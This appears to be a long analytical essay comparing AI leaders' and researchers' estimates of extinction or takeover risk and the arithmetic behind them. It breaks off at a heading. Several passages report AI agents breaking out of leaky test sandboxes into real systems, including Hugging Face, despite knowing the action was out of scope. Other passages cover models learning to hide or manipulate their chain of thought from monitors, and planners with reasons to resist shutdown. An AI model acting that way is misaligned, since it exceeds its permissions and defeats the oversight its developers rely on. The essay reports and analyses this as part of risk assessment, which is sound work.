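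On the day Amodei published the essay, CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. The Stochastic Parrot's *We Asked Nine AI Models If They Want to Kill Everyone* (2026), an article on an AI-run site, quotes his reply that he agreed with Coxon "more than he disagreed". Coxon had claimed, among other things, that insiders expect a possible extinction, that they hide their fear, and that the companies are gambling with people's lives. Someone could accept only two of these three claims and give the same answer. The reply confirms that Amodei takes extinction seriously, but nobody can derive a probability from it.

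He was blunter about other companies the next morning. "For too long the industry lied" about the risks, he told Jo Ling Kent in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, adding, "We need to slow down." He presumably meant that the industry had falsely claimed the risks were small. If so, his remark supports Coxon's complaint that executives soften their language in public, and raises the question of whether the 25% figure was softened too.

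In his second essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risks depend on what developers and governments choose to do, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small".

This is compatible with his 10–25%, but it changes what the range is about. Suppose he thinks that careful development carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and careless development a 50% risk. If c is the probability that the world is careless, then

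0.02 × (1 − c) + 0.50 × c = overall risk.

c is about 48% if the overall risk is 25%, and about 17% if it is 10%. With these invented numbers, nearly all of his fear is that people will behave badly. Someone who trusted governments and companies more could share all his beliefs about the technology and still estimate the risk at 4%.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, seems to have made a similar distinction in 2025, when he told Lex Fridman that he was optimistic about p(doom) but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He presumably meant the risk if nobody responds to it.

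The 2% risk from careful development is the weakest figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs, but hardly argues for it. Hubinger and his colleagues had said in September that no plan for aligning a superintelligence exists. If they are right, the risk from careful development might be 20% instead of 2%, and good behaviour alone could not bring the total risk below 20%.

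### Musk, Altman and Hassabis

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has come closer than Amodei to a complete forecast of extinction. At a conference in March 2024 he said there was some chance that AI "will end humanity", and that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that the chance was about 10% or 20%. Musk was clear about the event, but he took the number from Hinton, who calls such numbers wild guesses, including his own, so Musk's agreement adds little evidence for it.

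A year later, Musk gave a time frame. Senator Ted Cruz asked him on his podcast how real the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity was, and Musk answered that it was 20% likely, maybe 10%. When Cruz asked about the time frame, Musk said five to ten years. At face value, that is a 10–20% chance of extinction by some date between 2030 and 2035, which is at least as alarming as Hubinger's forecast. Musk may instead have meant that robots would become capable of annihilating humanity in that time. Later reports of his estimate rarely include the time frame. In September 2026, for example, Axios put his p(doom) at "around 20%" and gave no dates.

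Sam Altman of OpenAI has been warning about AI for longer than either of them, generally without giving a percentage. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was referring to extinction, but "greatest" only ranks the threat against others. If asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war each had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity this century, a 0.2% chance would make machine intelligence the greatest threat.

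A few months later he told an audience that AI would "probably, most likely" lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The second half of the sentence suggests that he was at least partly joking, so the remark doesn't belong in a list of forecasts, even though it literally implies a probability above 50%. In January 2023, when an interviewer asked about the best and worst cases, he described the worst as "lights out for all of us", without saying how likely he thought it was.

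Over the eleven years to September 2026, his warnings moved from a hypothetical machine to his own company's products. "These models are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities," he told Axios, "and we are just sailing in unknown waters." We can't tell whether his estimate of the danger rose, because he never gave figures that could be compared.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and ran it for many years, declines to give a number. When Fridman asked for his p(doom) in July 2025, he replied that a figure would imply a level of precision "that is not there". He said only that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". Appearing with Amodei at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that once AI matches people at nearly everything, "we would be in uncharted territory".

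"Non-zero" excludes almost nothing, since even a one-in-a-billion risk is above zero. "Non-negligible" is more useful because hardly anyone would apply it to a one-in-a-million chance, but people would still apply it to both 1% and 30%. His objection to false precision is a fair reason not to give a figure such as 17%, but a less convincing reason to say nothing further. He could express the same ignorance as a range, such as 1% to 30%, as Amodei attempts to do with 10–25%. Outsiders would then know whether he thinks Hubinger's figure is absurd.

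The four men disagree less about policy than their figures might suggest. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call to slow down almost at once. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, lists Hassabis as another supporter and suspects all four of wanting protection from competitors. Whatever their motives, a man who puts the risk at 25% and one who declines to give a figure reached the same position on the same weekend. Outsiders therefore can't infer an executive's p(doom) from the policy he supports.

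### Why they build it anyway

Amodei's first reason is that he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century", and CBS News quotes him asking whether AI could make medical research go ten times faster. The reason is also personal, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Fortune (2025) describes his "profound anger" when people call him a doomer.

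This is a strong reason to build AI eventually, but less of a reason to build it fast. About 60 million people die each year. Even if AI prevented all these deaths from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would mean about 60 million more deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 1% of the eight billion people now alive, or 80 million. So on these very generous assumptions about AI, a one-year delay is worth it if it lowers the risk by one point, even without counting future generations. Amodei's September position, that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, fits this arithmetic better than his January position.

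His second reason is that others, including authoritarian states, will build it if Anthropic doesn't. Altman made a similar argument about Google in a 2015 email to Musk, which later came out in court. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He and Musk co-founded OpenAI within months.

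Musk explained xAI, which he started in 2023, by saying that the safest AI would be as curious as possible, since it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. Two years later, after releasing the model Grok 4, he said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the chance that AI would not be good, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". That explains why he wants to take part, but doesn't show that his involvement makes anyone safer. Hassabis mostly cites science, and has long described his aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else.

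### Whether a careful company lowers the risk

Amodei says that Anthropic makes the world safer than it would be if the company did not exist, which goes further than saying that somebody else would build AI anyway. This is consistent with his estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which is up to 25%, though critics often find the combination absurd. The estimate is for the world with Anthropic in it, and his claim compares that world with one without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

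A careful company can speed up the development of superintelligence and still lower the risk of catastrophe, provided its safety methods reduce the risk by more than the added competition raises it. Suppose that without the company there is a 60% chance that somebody builds superintelligence within ten years, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if they do. The ten-year risk is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. Now suppose the company joins. Competition raises the chance of superintelligence within ten years to 80%, but the company's safety methods spread through the industry and cut the chance that it ends in catastrophe to 25%. The risk is now 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. The chief executive can then truthfully announce a 20% chance of catastrophe and say that his company has lowered it.

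The result depends on how far the chance of failure falls. If it falls to 30%, the two effects cancel out, since 0.8 × 0.3 is again 24%. Faster progress also leaves less time for alignment research. If the lost time raises the chance of failure by eight points, from 25% to 33%, the ten-year risk becomes 26.4%, so the company has increased the risk despite its good intentions.

The company could raise the risk of catastrophe by 2036 and still lower the risk overall. If superintelligence will eventually arrive whatever anyone does, the speed of progress doesn't affect whether it comes, and the overall risk is the chance of failure, which is 40% without the company and 33% with it. Amodei gives no time horizon, so his claim might be true over one period and false over the other.

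He acknowledges the conflict. The "Race to the Top", his name for the way good practice spreads from one company to its competitors, works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He concedes in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Critics could use this to argue that a company that stayed slightly behind might keep much of its influence on safety while accelerating the field less.

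His evidence for the influence is partly anecdotal. When recruits choose Anthropic over other companies, he asks them to tell those companies that some responsible practice was the reason, and he says the companies then become much more interested in that practice. Embedded evaluators, who are independent inspectors with the same access as an employee, are a better example. Anthropic committed to them in September, and by November the White House was advocating similar steps across the industry. Anthropic has also delayed training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and it kept Mythos from the public at some commercial cost.

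However, Amodei told Chang in June that Anthropic was "very far ahead right now on model quality" and was using its model Claude to help develop new ones. Three months later, he said the industry's use of AI models to help develop new ones was a main reason progress had become dangerously fast. Both effects in the example are therefore real, but nobody has measured either. A second summary of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* includes his caveat that the company's actions cannot guarantee safety.

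Another difficulty with the argument is that anyone can make it. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they did not trust Google, Amodei left OpenAI because he did not trust its leaders, and Musk started xAI because he trusted none of them. Each founder took the existing race as given and asked whether another, more careful company would improve it. Each might have been right about his own company's effect at the time, but at most one of the companies can be the most careful, and every new competitor gave the others a reason to hurry.

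Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't say how high the risk would have to be, but a one-in-four chance of things going really, really badly is evidently not high enough.

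## Split estimates, ranges and warnings without a number

Paul Christiano gives separate probabilities for the outcomes that Amodei combines in a single range. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), published in March, listed his estimate as 10–20%, between the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2% and Yudkowsky's figure of over 90%. In April, after people had misread some numbers he gave on a podcast, he published a LessWrong post that divided the question into separate outcomes.

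### Christiano's figures in 2023

He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. The table gives the main figures from the post and his replies to readers in the comments.

| Probability | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | Most humans die from something other than a takeover, such as a more destructive war | Within ten years of powerful AI |
| 11% | Most humans die because of an AI takeover | Within ten years of powerful AI |
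| 15% | AI systems that humans built take over | All efforts at prevention included |
| 20% | Most humans die, with or without a takeover | Within ten years of powerful AI |
| 22% | AI takes over, including AI that earlier AI built | No limit stated, but he put nearly all of it within the same ten years |
| 46% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Within ten years of powerful AI |
| 50% | AI systems that humans built take over | Nobody makes any effort to avoid it |
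| 80–90% | AI eventually takes over | Nobody ever makes any effort, and nothing else goes wrong first |

The larger figures are mostly sums of smaller ones. The 20% for mass death is 11% from takeovers plus 9% from other causes. To reach 46%, he added the 22% for takeovers, the 9% for other mass death, and 15% for futures that people ruin in some other way, such as by creating a permanent dystopia or driving themselves crazy.

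A journalist could therefore have reported Christiano's estimate of the risk from AI as 11%, 22% or 46% with equal accuracy. One careful reader, whose own estimate of an irreversibly bad future was 80–90%, had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%, and was surprised that they disagreed so little.

None of these figures is a probability of extinction. By "most humans" Christiano meant more than half, so his 20% is an upper limit on the chance that everyone dies in those ten years. He put the chance of a ruined future at 46%, which includes a 26% chance that the future is ruined but most people are still alive. He thought people might survive a takeover mainly because the AI systems would care about them a little.

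The ten years also start only when somebody builds powerful AI. The notes to a later 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, give his timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If he had roughly the same kind of AI in mind, his estimates imply about a 3% chance of a takeover by 2030 (0.15 × 0.22).

He warned readers not to rely on any of these estimates. He told them to treat the percentages as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

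### The statement of September 2026

Christiano returned to OpenAI in September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, he became a director of the Foundation and a member of its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across all of OpenAI. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's own board. News reports of his role differed. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and its nonprofit, while Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he was joining a "nonprofit safety team".

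In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote of a "meaningful risk" that accelerating AI leads to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A footnote gives his numbers, which are 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Semafor and Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, both quoted the phrase without a number. Without the footnote, a reader could take "meaningful" to mean anything from 1% to 50%.

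Christiano's argument has two parts. The first is that automating AI research could greatly speed up AI progress. OpenAI had predicted that its systems might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and he thought it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. After that, better AI would provide more and better AI researchers, which would improve the AI further. If this feedback loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and the shortage of computing power, the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade, and he believed the result would be superintelligence. The second part is that companies train AI agents to maximize reward, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thought recent incidents had shown that this danger was more than theoretical.

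The event in Christiano's 2026 statement is close to the takeover in his 2023 estimate, and much narrower than the ruined future to which he gave 46%. The timing changed most, from roughly 3% by 2030, on the rough calculation above, to 15% by September 2029. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that, except for the timing, the world Christiano now describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016.

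That understates the change a little. In 2023 Christiano expected the danger to arise after society had come to depend on AI. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that the most likely way for people to die involves having "deployed a lot of A.I. everywhere". In 2026 he was worried about a process that could begin inside a few companies' research departments, where outsiders would have much less time to notice it.

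He was no surer of his numbers than before, and described them as subjective beliefs not based on a precise model. But he had become firmer about what follows if superintelligence arrives too soon. In 2023 he had little sympathy for anyone confident that the problem would be real and hard to fix. Now he expected people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and wrote that most people could die if that happened. Semafor printed the remark about deaths without that condition.

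### From 4% to "more like a 10% risk"

Ten weeks later Christiano seemed to have more than doubled his estimate for the coming year. Speaking as a private citizen, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the chance of a takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thought the risk was significantly higher than 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions that slow them down much. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

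Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, read this as an estimate of 10%, but someone who still believed 4% could have used the same words. In ratio terms, 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%, since 10% is two and a half times 4% and 4% is four times 1%. The board member's estimate probably did rise, though how far is unclear. Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month, and he told Patel that the prospect of very powerful AI had been on his mind especially in the last few weeks.

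In Toronto the week before, he had opened the Hinton Lectures, an annual series organised by Geoffrey Hinton, by saying there was a "high risk" of a takeover within three years. He defined a takeover, according to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and anyone who tries to stop them is as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, he said, a takeover in that period is "something like a coin flip". He hoped governments would intervene and make the real figure lower. His 15% from September allowed for that possibility, so the two estimates are compatible.

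In his most quoted remark, which gave no number, he told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. For that to be true, a typical listener must be more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer, which causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so the chance would have to be above roughly 25%. A 15% chance of losing control by 2029 is too low, particularly as he expects some people to survive. Either he had become more pessimistic since September or he places much of the risk after 2029.

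Others overstated the remark when they repeated it. Wells's subheading quotes Christiano as saying that AI will "probably kill most of us", but the most likely cause of death could have only a 30% chance, leaving a 70% chance of dying from something else. In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, Wilkins (2026) describes AI accidents becoming the leading cause of death "in a matter of months", although Christiano was talking about how his listeners would die, whenever that happens. Wilkins also quotes him as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance of being dead, enslaved or caught up in collateral damage within a year. That covers more than a takeover, but the quotation is second-hand and fits poorly with what he told Patel.

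### Leike's range of 10–90%

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI before he moved to Anthropic in 2024, gave his p(doom) in 2023 as 10–90%. His uncertainty matters more than most people's, though the range is often quoted as a joke about how little anyone knows. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes him as one of the key people in charge of solving alignment's technical problems and judging whether they have been solved.

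He may have had two or more pictures of the problem in mind. Suppose that alignment is either fairly easy, in which case the risk is 10%, or very hard, in which case it is 90%, and that he can't tell which. He then does have a single probability, whether or not he states it. If w is his probability that alignment is hard, it is

0.9 × w + 0.1 × (1 − w),

which comes to 50% if he thinks the two equally likely and 26% if he gives the hard case one chance in five. Anyone who wants to use his range in this sense needs to ask him for w.

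The range may instead describe how far he expects his estimate to move. In 2023, a reader asked Christiano how much his numbers would shift if he reviewed all the public evidence and thought very hard. A consistent forecaster can expect her estimate to move a long way, but she can't expect it to move in a particular direction, because if she did, she would already have moved it. For example, someone whose estimate is equally likely to be 10% or 90% by next year should be at 50% today.

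Leike may instead have been declining to commit himself. On that reading, he has ruled out both the view that the danger is remote and the view that disaster is nearly certain, but has no opinion about anything in between, and so has no average estimate to give.

These readings can call for different decisions, but a wide range can settle a decision as well as a precise number when a precaution does little harm. Suppose a precaution removes a tenth of the risk, whatever the risk is, and does society as much harm as adding half a percentage point to that risk. If the risk is 10%, the precaution removes one percentage point, and if it is 90%, it removes nine, so a government should adopt it on any of the three readings.

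Now suppose the precaution costs three points. It is then worth having only if the risk is above 30%, and Leike's range extends both above and below that. If the easy and hard cases are equally likely, the average risk is 50%, and acting now gains five points for a cost of three, a net gain of two. If he expects to learn next year which case is right, it may be better to wait. Waiting gains nothing in the easy case and six points in the hard one (nine minus three), an average of three. Waiting is therefore better only if a year of delay adds less than one point of risk. If the risk during that year is Christiano's 4%, going without a precaution that removes a tenth of it adds about 0.4 points, so waiting is still better. If Leike was declining to commit himself, his range doesn't help the government make this choice, and it has to find another adviser.

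Leike was more hopeful in January 2026, when he argued that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable. That makes the top of his old range harder to attribute to him now, but a company rushing to build superintelligence could still fail to solve alignment, so someone could agree with him and put the risk at 5% or at 40%.

### One sentence in May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed.

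The sentence is unusually clear about the event, which is extinction, but it gives no probability, deadline or condition. Signatories are committed to believing that AI poses some risk of extinction and that the risk is large enough to deserve serious effort from the whole world. They have not agreed to slow down or stop building AI, or to accept regulation.

Someone who put the chance of extinction at only 0.1% could sign the statement without exaggerating, because that chance amounts to eight million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, a little more than the official worldwide toll of Covid-19. At one in a billion, the expected toll is eight people, and only a signatory who gave enormous weight to future generations could call the risk a global priority.

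There is no upper limit, and the signatories' estimates differed widely. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton as giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. It also quotes him in April 2024 as putting "the existential threat" at more than 50%. Hassabis has never gone beyond "non-negligible".

Bensinger and colleagues quote the statement just before giving their own view that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. The senior scientists who signed the statement endorsed only a weaker claim, which someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 95% can both accept. That is presumably why so many of them were willing to sign. The statement was good evidence in 2023 that the subject was respectable, but readers can infer little from it about how large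 any signatory thought the risk was.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

The July 2026 letter was more definite. It asked the US government to support ways of slowing automated AI development. Reports of the number who signed range from 1,100 to 1,400. The lower counts may just be earlier, since an open letter can keep gaining signatures. "At least 1,100" is consistent with all the reports, and the exact number doesn't affect what follows.

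A signatory wants the means of slowing down to exist, but may not want to use them yet. A researcher might think there is a 2% chance that next year's models turn out to be much more dangerous than she expects. If she would put the risk of extinction at 20% in that case and 0.1% otherwise, her overall estimate is about 0.5%, and about four-fifths of it comes from the dangerous case. She could reasonably oppose a slowdown today and still sign, because she would badly want a way to stop if the models did turn out to be that dangerous.

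Someone who gives extinction no chance could also sign, because he fears cyberattacks or a dictatorship, or thinks that research is moving too fast for anyone to check it. So the letter is better evidence about policy than about p(doom). It shows that more than a thousand people whose employers are racing each other would like a way to slow the race, but not what share of them expect to die of AI.

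### Pachocki's essay

Jakub Pachocki, who signed the letter and succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, explained his position at length in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He gives no probability and never mentions extinction. He wants to avoid a future in which humans lose control and nobody can fulfil the hope that they "are not left behind", which is closer to disempowerment than to extinction.

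He strongly expects that progress at this speed could continue until AI systems improve themselves, and he is concerned that nobody is ready for the consequences. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that he hopes the industry slows down. More exactly, he hopes voluntary slowdowns become common until companies share safety standards, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

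His reasons are more useful than another p(doom) would have been, because an outsider can ask OpenAI next year whether the problems he describes have eased. OpenAI checks whether its models are aligned mainly by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. The company avoids training that reasoning directly, so that the model has no incentive to hide bad intentions in it. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable, in part because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which the company does have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing their reasoning down.

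The essay still sets loose limits on what he can believe. If AI would prevent every death, which is a generous assumption, a one-year delay would mean 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of the eight billion people now alive. Anyone who wants that delay purely for their sake must think it would cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points, so they must put the risk at 0.75% or more to begin with. The minimum is lower if he expects AI to prevent fewer deaths, or if he also cares about future generations or disempowerment.

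Pachocki is also unlikely to think disaster is 90% likely, since he objects only to "maximum speed" and plans to keep building an automated AI researcher. He argues that OpenAI has to work on self-improving AI to stay at the frontier, and that the world needs powerful, aligned systems to defend itself against dangerous ones. Anything from about 1% to perhaps 50% would fit what he wrote. Christiano said that the essay resonated with him, but that doesn't mean Pachocki shares Christiano's 15% estimate.

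## Senior researchers who put the risk low

Christiano and Pachocki have colleagues and rivals, just as experienced, who think extinction is very unlikely. For AI to kill everyone on its own initiative, four things have to happen. Somebody has to build a system that is capable enough, the system has to have a motive, people have to fail to stop it, and it has to reach every last survivor. Doubting any one of these can produce a low number:

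P(extinction) = P(capability) × P(motive, given capability) × P(failed response, given both) × P(everyone dies, given all three).

A researcher who gives these four conditions probabilities of 50%, 20%, 50% and 20% has an overall estimate of 1%, although she thinks none of them far-fetched. To reach one in a million, she has to be much more doubtful, giving each about one chance in 32 if she doubts them all equally. The formula also leaves out the possibility that people use an obedient AI to kill everyone, so she needs a separate reason to think that unlikely.

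### LeCun on motive

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, now chairs a start-up called AMI Labs. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and is the only one of the three who isn't deeply concerned about AI. Forlini (2026) reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The "zero concerns" in her headline, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, referred to the recent incidents with rogue agents, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

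LeCun also told Axios that any guess is a wild one but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". If he thinks a nuclear holocaust has a 1% chance this century, "a lot less" might mean 0.1% or 0.01%. He gave no deadline. It's also unclear whether he meant extinction, since some people would probably survive a nuclear war.

LeCun's best-known argument, which he made with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in 2019, is that the urge to dominate comes from evolution. AI never went through evolution, so a machine could be very intelligent without having that urge. Engineers decide a machine's objectives. LeCun would like them to build systems that learn a model of the world, use it to predict the result of each possible action, and then choose a plan. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he describes systems that plan actions "so as to fulfill an objective". Some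 of the objectives would be guardrails that the system could not unlearn, such as a rule for a kitchen robot about holding a knife near people.

The usual reply is that a machine doesn't need an urge to dominate to be dangerous. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot fetching coffee can't finish if somebody switches it off, so a good enough planner has a reason to prevent that, even if it places no value on its own survival. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because gathering resources and avoiding shutdown help achieve very different goals. The argument applies to LeCun's design as much as to any other, since a system that predicts the consequences of its actions will also predict being switched off.

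LeCun can answer that a guardrail would forbid resistance, but engineers would then have to write guardrails that work on something cleverer than they are. A rule about knives is fairly easy to state, but nobody knows how to state "leave people in control" so precisely that a superintelligence couldn't follow the wording and still defeat the purpose.

He also doubts that today's AI is very capable. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he said at an event that almost no current AI agents can predict the results of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous". So he accepts that badly designed agents could do harm, but doesn't think they understand the world well enough to threaten everyone.

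LeCun's low estimate depends more than he admits on his doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence. His argument about built-in objectives applies to machines of his own design, whereas the frontier labs are mostly building agents out of language models. Suppose there is a 5% chance that language models lead to superintelligence, and a 20% chance that it then kills everyone. The overall risk would be 1%, which would worry most people at least a little. To be unworried, LeCun must therefore be much more than 95% sure that language models won't get there. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in the answer because his company is betting on a different approach.

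The recent break-ins are a partial test of his views. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the labs had put them in leaky sandboxes, the test environments meant to keep AI sealed off. He called the incidents "totally preventable". Some security experts take a similar view. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the break-ins had generally been security incidents. But he declined to predict the future and thought alignment looked much harder than his own work.

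Anthropic at first said something similar about its own models. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems on three occasions, during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and it mostly blamed operations. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more of the blame on the models. Hall reports that Anthropic found the faulty tests had made the break-ins possible, but the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to act. LeCun is right that a better sandbox would have stopped them, but Anthropic's finding counts against his claim that such agents only do what people ask.

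LeCun's less charitable explanation is that Amodei's fears come from effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with risks from AI. Amodei denies being an adherent. Even if LeCun is right about where the fears came from, he would still have to show that they are mistaken.

### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Nathan Lambert takes the dangers of AI more seriously than LeCun does, but he also dismisses the risk of extinction. He runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for the open science of frontier AI, and used to lead post-training, the later stages of a model's training, at the Allen Institute for AI. Neither is a frontier lab, but he has experience building language models.

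On 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon resigned, Lambert published the essay *One resignation turned the embers* in his newsletter, Interconnects. He called the probability of complete extinction "so low it isn't worth discussing". He thought cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks were worth debating, and objected to people who dismiss all AI risk because no such disaster has happened yet. He gave no time horizon or percentage, so his estimate could be 0.1% or far lower.

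Lambert's doubt is mainly about how fast AI capability will grow. People who expect superintelligence soon usually expect recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop that Christiano described. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, Lambert argued that this requires a closed loop in which each generation brings a bigger gain than the last, without friction building up. He agreed that AI was becoming central to AI research, but expected friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

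One source of friction is that AI can automate only narrow research. An agent can run experiments all night to lower a model's error on one test, but users don't always find the resulting model more useful. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, and Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of good post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He remembers the excitement when he was a doctoral student about AutoML, software that was supposed to design AI models automatically, but it never changed his job.

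Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Office politics is another obstacle, because managers decide who gets the computing power, and Lambert thinks they are unlikely to let an AI use billions of dollars' worth of it to run experiments from start to finish by itself.

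He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Applied to research, it says

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s),

where *a* is the share of the work that AI can do and *s* is how many times faster it does that share. If AI can do half the work, research can never go more than twice as fast, even if AI does its half instantly, because people still have to do the rest at the old speed.

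### One doubling at Anthropic

The best test of this argument so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

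This counts against Lambert's straight line, which should not have become twice as steep. It also shows that AI's help with research now affects how fast models improve, whereas a sceptic might have expected it only to save engineers time. But Lambert had predicted a year or more of rapid progress while companies made the easiest improvements, and he expected AI to master well-specified tasks first. METR's result is therefore compatible with a single large gain that then levels off.

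Under Amdahl's law, one measurement of how much AI speeds up research can't show how much further the speedup could go. Research goes twice as fast if AI does half of the work instantly, and it can't go any faster unless AI takes on more of the work. It also goes twice as fast if AI does three-quarters of the work at three times the old speed, but then the limit is four times the original pace. A reader of Interconnects asked Lambert whether the friction was fixed or "just today's bottleneck". If AI learns to do 95% of the work, the limit rises to 20 times the original pace. Another doubling within a year or so would be strong evidence against Lambert's view, while a steady pace would support it.

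Other evidence from the autumn is weaker, but it mostly supports the same conclusion as METR's. The programmer Ruben Bloom took part in METR's 2025 study, in which experienced developers took about 19% longer to do their work when they used AI tools. According to the newsletter *AI #185*, he now reports working 10 to 50 times faster on some projects. That is one man's impression, and Lambert already expected AI to automate engineering. The newsletter also reports that an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, less than two weeks after the company began training it. Lambert expected superhuman mathematics too, but that result is hard to reconcile with his view that models have massive limitations in intuition and creativity.

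If Lambert is right about friction and the pace at Anthropic stays at its new level, ten years of work would bring as much progress as twenty years at the old pace. That might well be enough for superintelligence by 2036, even without a runaway loop. His argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will escape everyone's control within months, but a much weaker reason to think extinction is not worth discussing.

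The rest of his confidence seems to come from how he expects people to respond. He writes that each risk will have its own solutions. He wants society to rely on science and the rule of law, with more openness from the labs and punishment for those that commit crimes. But he isn't optimistic that the labs will become careful enough, because of the financial pressure on them. If he is right, outside scientists and governments will have to do most of the work of reducing the risks.

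Lambert is also fairly relaxed about AI agents' motives. He thinks the agents in recent incidents were trying to do their assigned tasks, which he calls "a huge win". A reader replied that people will sooner or later give any widely used system a mistaken or malicious instruction, so obedience isn't enough to make it safe. The reader also quoted a finding by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that OpenAI's agents knew hacking Hugging Face was "out of scope" and very rarely let this limit them. The reader thought he and Lambert disagreed mostly about whether progress would soon level off. This is probably right, because Lambert's optimism about motives and people's response is much easier to defend if models stay roughly as capable as they are now.

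### Achiam's one in a million

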